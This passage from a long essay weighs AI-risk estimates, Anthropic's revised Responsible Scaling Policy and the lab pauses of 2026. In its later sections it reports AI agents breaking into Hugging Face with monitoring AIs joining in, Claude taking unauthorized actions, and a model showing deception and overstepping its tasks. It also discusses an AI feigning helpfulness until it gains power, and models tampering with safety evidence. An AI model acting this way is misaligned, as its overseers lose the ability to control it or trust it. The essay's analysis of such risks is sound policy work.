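| −6 to −5 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.42 points | 1 | No |
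| −1 to 0 | 27% | 50% | 23 points | 1 | Yes |

Both steps multiply the odds by e, or about 2.7, so they have the same log-odds score, but the second adds about 55 times as much to the chance of survival. Because a log-odds score reflects the proportional change in the odds, it is a reasonable measure of how much someone has achieved in a bad situation. It is a poor guide to how much money or progress to give up for a step, because that depends on how much the step raises the chance of survival.

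Yudkowsky seems to accept this. He says he worked hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, where the curve is steepest, and that he has since let himself ease off a little.

Steps near the bottom are more useful than they look if others follow. Six steps take x from −6 to 0 and the chance of survival from 0.25% to 50%. Leave out any one of them, including the first, and the chance ends at 27%. The first step seemed to add only 0.42 points, but it is worth 23 if the other five happen. (This assumes that the steps simply add up, which isn't true of safety practices that work only in combination.)

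Uncertainty about the starting point also affects how much an improvement is worth. Suppose a grader thinks there is a 90% chance that x is −6 and a 10% chance that it is −1. One step raises the overall chance of survival from 2.9% to 5.6%, and 2.3 of those 2.7 percentage points come from the case where x starts at −1. Someone who mostly agrees with Yudkowsky should therefore value a lab's improvements mainly for what they would achieve if he is wrong. The grader still assigns a 90% probability to the pessimistic case, so this differs from the wishful planning Yudkowsky warns against.

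### Success without dignity

In 2023 Karnofsky described how humanity might survive AI despite handling it badly, which he called "success without dignity". He put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the communities working on such risks hardly grew and had no surprising insights. At a 10% chance, x is about −2.2, and one more step would raise the chance to 23%.

In the first of his scenario's two stages, developers build AIs of roughly human ability that do useful work without causing a disaster. He thinks this could be easy or extremely hard. A model that has learned from vast amounts of human writing probably has a concept of what its supervisor wants, and a little more training might be enough to make it act on that. Developers could also train AIs to find faults in other AIs, and attack their own models to expose dangerous behaviour.

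In the second stage, people use these AIs to protect themselves before anyone builds something much more dangerous. The AIs might find a method of alignment that takes few resources, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or fix so many security holes that even very capable AIs can't escape.

Karnofsky expects fallible safety methods, rules that companies can game, and reckless people inside even the best labs. But he argues that most successful human ventures, such as the eradication of smallpox, look like a mess up close. He compares society's defences to a bednet with gaping holes. The net may still help, and the person sleeping under it won't necessarily get malaria.

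Successful and failed ventures both look messy, so a lab's incompetence doesn't show that disaster will follow, but the messiness of successful ventures isn't much reason for hope either. The smallpox campaign could miss a village and go back later, whereas Yudkowsky thinks humanity won't get a second attempt at aligning a superhuman AI. A bednet that stops nine bites in ten is a great help if few mosquitoes carry malaria, but not if hundreds do and one bite is enough to infect someone.

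Karnofsky lists three objections himself:

- AI might quickly become far more capable than its supervisors, leaving no useful period at human level.
- An AI might need ambitious goals of its own to reach even human ability.
- A few misaligned AIs might cause a catastrophe even if aligned ones greatly outnumber them.

He finds each of these objections plausible but less than 50% likely. The chance that at least one is true could be higher. If each had a 45% chance of being true, independently of the others, and any one were fatal, humanity's chance of success would be 0.55³, or about 17%. That chance would be higher if the objections tended to be true or false together. Either way, the figures are consistent with his claim that the chance is more than 10%, but they don't show that success is likely.

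### From the curve to a grade

Besides the starting point, a grader needs to know how much a lab's conduct affects survival. Suppose, unrealistically, that one lab decides the outcome. Let s be its safety score, let T be the score that gives an even chance of survival, and let k be the steepness of the curve. Then

p = 1/(1 + e^(−k(s − T)))

If T is 80 and k is 0.1, the lab's improvement from 45 to 70 raises the chance of survival from 3% to 27%, so the lab deserves a lot of credit. If k is 1, the same improvement raises the chance from practically zero to 0.005%. Nearly all of the increase in the chance of survival then happens between 75 and 85, so a simple pass mark of 80 is a good approximation.

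A steep curve is plausible if a single gap in a lab's defences is enough to ruin everything, as Yudkowsky fears would happen if someone stole a copy of an AGI's code. If each safeguard prevents some share of the possible disasters, the curve could plausibly be shallow. A critic who refuses partial credit is implicitly claiming that the curve is steep, and should explain why.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky would agree about many of a lab's choices anyway. Log-odds rise whenever the chance of survival does, so both measures rank a lab's options the same way. If a lab can make its models safer without giving anything up, it should, whether x is −6 or −1. Pass-or-fail grading can hide the difference between two failing options but won't reverse their order.

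They would also both mark down a lab whose overall effect is harmful. Suppose its safety research adds half a step, but its releases speed up its rivals enough to remove a full step. Starting from −1, the chance of survival falls from 27% to 18%, and starting from −6, it falls from 0.25% to 0.15%. A marginal standard has to subtract the harm, so any credit Anthropic gets for its research has to be weighed against its effect on the race.

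The starting point matters more when a lab has to choose between a small, certain gain and a larger, unlikely one. Suppose the lab can either advance one step for certain or try something with a 10% chance of advancing it six steps and otherwise none.

| Starting point | Chance after the certain step | Chance with the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| x = −6 | 0.67% | 5.2% |
| x = −1 | 50% | 34% |

Near the bottom, the long shot is much better. Karnofsky complains that people who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value little except buying time and finding brilliant researchers. He thinks ordinary work on security, standards and communication also matters, which makes sense if x is nearer the middle.

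Yudkowsky is suspicious of long shots for a different reason. He thinks a plan that seems to have a 40% chance of working in an untested field like this one really has practically no chance. If the true chance in the example were 0.1% instead of 10%, the long shot would leave the chance of survival at 0.3%, and the certain step would be better even from −6.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky now thinks worse of how people are handling AI but is more hopeful about the result. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, he rated humanity's handling of AI close to 0 out of 10. He had watched moderate attempts at regulation fail and companies behave recklessly without much consequence. Yet he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 even if this poor handling continued. His 2023 estimate was only a minimum,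 so his view may have changed less than the two figures suggest.

Karnofsky saw some technical reasons for optimism. For two and a half years, researchers had been able to study models that were capable enough to be informative but too weak to take over. Some earlier writers had expected AI to move straight past that stage. Developers were also training models mostly on fairly short, narrow tasks, which give a model little practice at gathering power, though he expected the tasks to get longer. Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife co-founded it, which could bias his assessment, but outsiders can check much of this evidence.

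Yudkowsky hasn't softened his view of how hard the problem is. In August 2026 he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Resolution. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, which means aligning AI much smarter than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving strongly disagreed.

Yudkowsky has changed his emphasis on policy. In 2022 he called survival unattainable, and predicted that if the careful labs held back, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, still expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, but they say a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert it. That gives governments something to aim for, but it doesn't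 show that Yudkowsky expects them to do it.

The evidence on alignment doesn't clearly favour either of them. Good behaviour by current models is weak evidence of safety because, as Karnofsky himself points out, an AI that wanted power might do best to be perfectly helpful until people had put it in charge of everything. Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hopes AIs will find the solution themselves, which is much like Karnofsky's second stage.

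Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. That puts Christiano at x = 0 on the curve, close to Karnofsky. He also wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. These views are consistent, because one step from 0 would raise the chance of survival from 50% to 73%, which makes even odds a poor reason to carry on as before.

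The break-ins of 2026 are bad news for monitoring. Karnofsky had written that if he were an AI with three other AIs watching him and researchers probing his mind, he would consider a takeover pretty hopeless. But hundreds of OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and using AIs to monitor other AIs will do little good if the monitors join in. Still, people found out what had happened, and OpenAI then added monitoring. Karnofsky's scenario depends on labs getting such warnings while AIs are still too weak to do irreparable damage, and on labs acting on those warnings.

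His scenario also requires AI to stay at roughly human level for long enough. He thinks a few months might be enough, since huge numbers of fast AIs could do thousands or even millions of person-years of work in that time. Events since 2023 have so far fit his view better than the older predictions of a sudden leap. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go as a counterexample, since AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

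The next stage could be much faster. Christiano puts the chance of a superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance, and the researcher Ege Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Even a 20% chance is high enough that a lab relying on Karnofsky's second stage should plan for a short one. The lab could say now which safety problems it will give its AIs first and how much computing power it will reserve for that work. Outsiders could then check whether it kept to the plan.

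## Whether a lab should pause when its rivals do not

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for a more dangerous model. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a lab that pauses alone may leave the world less safe. By the end of November, it had still delayed training its next model and held back others from release, without waiting for its rivals to agree.

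### The old promise

The early versions of the RSP sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own required controls. ASL-3, for example, is meant for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it repeated its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

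The promise always had exceptions, such as the clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a careless rival got ahead. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the 2023 post in which METR introduced the policies with his help. METR already suggested there that a company might carry on if other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including pressing hard for regulation. But the company would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

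Anthropic also changed the requirements in May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 protections. It decided that the protections need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, so the few employees able to steal one made little difference. The reasoning is sensible, but the change came at an awkward time, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements changed somewhat when they became inconvenient.

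Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while the others went ahead, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Version 3 therefore separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

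### One row of the table

The current version, 3.4, has a table of four danger thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one covers AI that automates research. For each, Anthropic gives its own plan and its recommendation for every frontier developer.

The row on automated research matters most for a pause. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The company also counts the threshold as crossed if two years of AI progress now happen in one, probably because of automation, and progress seems likely to speed up further. If models normally improve ninefold a year, through three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, they would improve 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year at the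 doubled pace.

| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and theft | Finish ambitious "moonshot" research on security, and get its own testers to find more ways round its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do | Make a strong argument that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
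| Insiders | Keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats | Make a strong argument that the models wouldn't significantly help even a malicious employee with full access to cause a catastrophe |
| Dangerous goals | Assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by looking inside them | Make a strong argument that the models don't have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
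| Evidence | Publish reports on the risks, with a review by at least one outside expert | Meet very high standards of evidence, since the models may have tampered with it |

The plan mostly lists actions, while the recommendation describes results. Anthropic could finish everything in the middle column and still be unable to make the arguments in the right-hand column. Under the old policy, being unable to make those arguments would have been a reason to stop.

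The gap is smaller elsewhere in the table. For the better-known weapons and for sabotage, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risks, which compares the company with its rivals even though its recommendation sets a fixed standard.

### Three commitments about competitors

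Anthropic retained some promises to delay, but they depend on what its competitors do. It uses "highly capable" to mean a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that its safeguards contain catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
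| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Firstpost's headline *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* is therefore slightly misleading, since Anthropic would still have to delay in two situations. But in the difficult case, where several labs are close together and at least one is careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

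A single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the commitment to match the others. If each of four relevant competitors independently has an 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

When the promises to delay apply also depends on the definition of "highly capable". In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace of progress doesn't count as a doubling, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Its reason was that a steady trend may well stay steady. But under this definition, AI could be doing a great deal of a lab's research before the promises apply.

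### Why a lab might promise to pause if others do

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory. Suppose two labs can each pause or race, and the outcomes have the following scores for the first lab.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 4 | 1 |

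The lab does better by racing whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would get 3 if they paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an unenforced promise to pause won't stop either lab from racing, because each gains by breaking its word.

A lab that cares only about safety shouldn't be so keen to beat a rival that has stopped. If racing past a paused rival scores 2 instead of 4, the lab prefers to pause when its rival pauses and to race when its rival races. It can then sincerely promise to pause if the other does. Let q be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing is better when

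3q > 2q + 1(1 − q)

which means that q has to be above one half. The lab's difficulty is now a lack of confidence in its rival, and inspections could help with that.

The 0 for pausing alone is the most disputed number in the table. If a lone pause scored 1.5, because it slowed the whole race or shocked a government into acting, the lab should pause whatever its rival did. The LessWrong commenter who thought that Anthropic's closure would probably be good must believe something like this. Anthropic's defence of version 3 depends on a low score, and Karnofsky has made the fullest case for one.

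### Karnofsky's case against the promise

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He says he is excited about it and that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of policies like the RSP. He wanted these policies to get companies working urgently on safeguards, test rules that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky's case begins with targets that Anthropic couldn't reach. The old policy implied that the company would have to protect its most capable future models from hackers working for governments. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. He saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time, except by pausing AI development, "potentially for years", or by restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could either try projects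 that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

He adds that the company's assessment of risks came under "distortive pressures". Such pressures could arise when declaring a model dangerous would trigger a requirement that nobody can meet, because everyone involved then has a reason to conclude that the model isn't dangerous.

Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a lab can no longer show that a risk is low, but nobody can show convincingly that it is high. Suppose a risk below 1% counts as low, one above 10% counts as high, and the best tests place a model's risk between 0.5% and 20%. The old policy would require the lab to stop, because the risk might be 20%. Governments and rivals would see no need for it to stop, because the risk might be 0.5%, so the lab would have to pause alone until the evidence improved.

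Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a good deal of work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Finally, Karnofsky argues that a lone pause in the grey zone would probably do harm. Less careful companies would go ahead, and most people would think Anthropic was raising a false alarm, which would make a later warning less credible. He accepts that pausing alone to warn people might one day be Anthropic's best option, but he thinks this depends so much on the evidence and politics of the moment that the company shouldn't commit in advance. According to an account by Fudan University, Anthropic had similarly argued in an earlier report that one lab's pause would accomplish much less than a verified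 pause by leading labs in several countries.

The most persuasive argument concerns the grey zone, where evidence of danger is unclear. Anyone who expects one clear test result to halt the world's labs needs to explain why the evidence on weapons stayed unclear for so long. The argument about careless rivals is weaker because it depends on how long the pause lasts and how far ahead the lab is.

### A promise people took seriously

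One objection is about honesty, since many people understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that the company is responsible for it. He still regrets that people treat the policy as a "sacred cow", and says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had expected that. Employees who joined because of the promise, or repeated it to their friends, have a fair complaint. Karnofsky is right that a company shouldn't keep a bad rule just because it once adopted it, but he can't expect people to rely as heavily on its next rule.

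Mowshowitz appreciates the admission, because he thinks a company that should never have made a commitment does better to say so than to keep pretending. He worries about what replaces the commitment, since Anthropic will now decide for itself whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, using arguments it finds reasonable.

The new procedures only partly address that worry. If Anthropic goes ahead with something dangerous partly because its rivals pose the same danger, it must explain how it compared itself with them and what it has done to warn the public. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it. These are better safeguards than a loosely worded exception, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make most of the other decisions. An outside review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or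 if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information an outside researcher would need.

The more damaging objection concerns the security target. If Anthropic had no realistic way to protect its models from governments in time, promising to have that protection before going further meant, in practice, promising to stop for a long time. Karnofsky treats this as a flaw in the policy's design. Someone who supported the policy because it might force a long halt would say it was about to work as intended.

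Karnofsky's problem also differs from Professor Procrastinate's, because he thinks that keeping the promise would be a mistake, not that Anthropic would be too weak to keep it. His reason is that he now has a better idea of how hard it is to secure a model against the strongest attackers. That is a good reason to revise the security target, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic also had to remove the promise to halt from its easier targets.

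The easier targets are where the old policy did best. Karnofsky believes that without something very like the RSP, Anthropic would never have made its models as resistant to misuse as they now are. The work needed researchers to build filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and other staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal. (He isn't sure that the result was worth all the effort.)

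He thinks such pressure comes from a company's wish to avoid embarrassment and doesn't need an ironclad promise. He may be right, but Anthropic had both the fear of embarrassment and the promise at the time, so its success with the filters doesn't show that fear alone would have been enough.

### Modest effort or a pause of years

The Future of Life Institute lists restoring the pause commitments among the changes that Anthropic could make with relatively modest effort. Karnofsky thinks that keeping them could have stopped the company for years. These assessments differ mostly because the Institute is describing the effort of changing the policy and Karnofsky is describing the effects of following it.

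A rough way to estimate those consequences is to multiply the chance that the promise forces a pause by the length of the pause. The figures here are invented.

| Promise to pause until | Chance of a pause | Length | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models are safe from government hackers | 50% | 24 months | 12 months |
| The filters against misuse are good enough | 20% | 2 months | 0.4 months, or about 12 days |

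Karnofsky's estimate of "years" applies to something like the top row. The Institute's phrase would be fair for the bottom row but is hard to defend for the whole set of commitments.

Anthropic could adopt a compromise by itself. According to its own table, it already expects to meet the recommended standards for the better-known weapons and for sabotage. It could restore its promise to pause whenever it falls below those standards, and leave the promise out for the security standards that it doesn't know how to reach. If its expectation is sound, the restored promise would rarely force it to pause. If the company thinks even this would be too restrictive, it must be less confident of meeting the standards than its table indicates.

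### The pauses of 2026

Two pauses at OpenAI soon tested the idea that competition keeps labs from stopping. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some further work because it had found that its upcoming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that it didn't need to slow down because its safety measures were solid enough.

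However, Anthropic was already holding back one model, although it was not slowing development in general. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best at the time. In the risk report the article covers, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

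On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some of its training environments. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which its models work. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes Anthropic as the second of the leading labs to reveal such a temporary pause.

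Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision was about release, and OpenAI evidently kept developing models, since it brought out a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

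Neither company waited for a treaty or other formal agreement. But each had just had an alarming accident, so it is hard to tell whether either was responding to the other's restraint.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He wanted labs to let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly an employee's access, democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators, the one part a company can carry out alone.

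Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objects to letting the industry police itself. He also points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. That is a reason for suspicion, because a slowdown that holds every company in place benefits the leader. A company that slows down before its rivals gives up some of that advantage, so its restraint is better evidence of sincerity than its calls for everyone to slow down.

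Amodei announced such a step on 30 November, in the sequel that sets out his case for the race to the top. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and other reporters make clear that the six-week delay applies to training. Some headlines, including CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), described it as a delay to a model's release. Anthropic had taken four separate measures.

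| Measure | What it holds up | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the pretraining of the next model | Development | After at least six weeks, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January |
| Pausing the general release of new frontier models | Release | When the classifiers that detect misuse are good enough |
| Limiting staff use of one frontier model | Internal use | No date given; Anthropic used the time for more tests and stronger monitoring |
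| Waiting before a new model helps to improve later ones | Development | 14 days after training, for each model that advances the frontier |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, before developers train it to behave in particular ways. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which would mainly give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve the model's alignment. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

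The pause on releases has a condition but no deadline, so it resembles the old RSP more than anything else on the list does. Anthropic found that its filters weren't good enough for more capable models and decided to hold those models back until the filters were. It made this decision alone, nine months after explaining why it could no longer promise to pause unilaterally.

### Six weeks or three days

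*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, or 13 weeks, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, reaches a very different figure in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His group's model implies that the delay will postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers will keep working during the six weeks, so they can begin the training run with better methods than they would have had without the delay.

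Both figures may be right. Staff who protect the model's weights get six more weeks before there are any new weights to steal. But if the aim is to slow AI down so that society can prepare, two or three days is almost nothing. The same estimate weakens Amodei's claim about sacrifice, since a delay that hardly slows Anthropic's research can't set it back far in the race, though it may postpone some sales.

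Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would slow AI progress more than the training delay, if Anthropic kept it up as AI took over more of the research. He expects it to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait repeats with each new model, so its delays add up, while the training delay happens only once.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. This is consistent with version 3, in which the company asks more of the industry than it promises to do alone. The shorter wait will at least show whether the idea works, but a critic could still ask why Anthropic chose 14 days instead of 30.

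### What the pauses show about feasibility

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. These are all reasons not to want a pause. The first could also explain why a pause by one country would fail, but none shows that companies are unable to stop. Anthropic's leaders have now ordered a short pause themselves, so by Estlund's test they were able to pause.

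He also writes that if the company ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". This is a large promise, and it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell what evidence would change its leaders' minds, so the promise reassures people less than a published threshold would.

The events of 2026 refute the broad claim that competition makes it impossible for a leading lab to hold anything back, but they are much better evidence about releases than about development. A lab that keeps a model from customers loses some revenue, but it can still use the model to help build the next one, and may even pull further ahead. In August, Anthropic said that it would withhold Model 2 but wasn't slowing down in general. A lab that halted development would lose its technical position as well as revenue, and the longest development delay that Anthropic has announced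 is six weeks.

The two kinds of pause also address different dangers. Holding back a release keeps a model away from terrorists and criminals, but it does little about the risk that the model escapes its developer's control or speeds up research dangerously, because the lab still runs it on its own computers. Limits on internal use help more with those two risks, so Anthropic's restrictions on its own staff deserve more attention than they got in the headlines.

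Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for pausing. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. Investors might also react very differently to a two-year pause. But a lab that refuses a six-week delay because its shareholders would punish it should be able to explain why they would react differently from Anthropic's.

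Critics were less impressed than investors. More than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, demanding a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz says the standard Anthropic sets for others is still "woefully inadequate" and that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety.

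He also notes Amodei's admission that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Amodei says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those employers then become more interested in the practices. A lab in second place could do the same. If so, a pause that lost Anthropic its lead would reduce its influence without ending it, and the score of 0 for pausing alone looks too pessimistic.

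### How long to pause alone

The case for pausing alone depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. Suppose that a lab is three months ahead of a careless rival. Its staff fix the most serious problems in the first month of a pause and achieve less in each later month. The pause does only slight harm while the lab is still ahead, and much more once the rival takes the lead.

| Month of the pause | Gain in safety | Harm from lost ground | Net effect |
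|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | +8 |
| Second | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 6 | −5 |

This lab should pause for two months even though its rival won't, and it has nothing to gain from extending the pause beyond the third. The risk that careless companies will take the lead is a good reason to resume before the fourth month, but not to refuse to pause at all. If the rival also paused, the harm in the fourth month might fall from 6 to 0.5, and a longer pause would be worthwhile. A lab with no lead would face a harm of 6 from the first month. On these figures, pausing for the first month would still be worthwhile, since the benefit is 10, but pausing for the second would not.

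The calculation changes if a safeguard does no good until it is complete. Protection against government hackers may be like that, since a capable attacker needs only one way in. If the work takes two years, a lab that pauses for six weeks gains little, and one that pauses for the full two years spends most of that time behind less careful companies. The second-best theorem gives a reason not to copy an ideal lab's pause while no rules bind the lab's rivals.

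Long pauses are therefore mainly a matter for governments, and here Amodei and his critics disagree less than they seem to. Amodei wants a federal agency to be able to block the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their capabilities, partly because this rewards companies for making their models safer. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.
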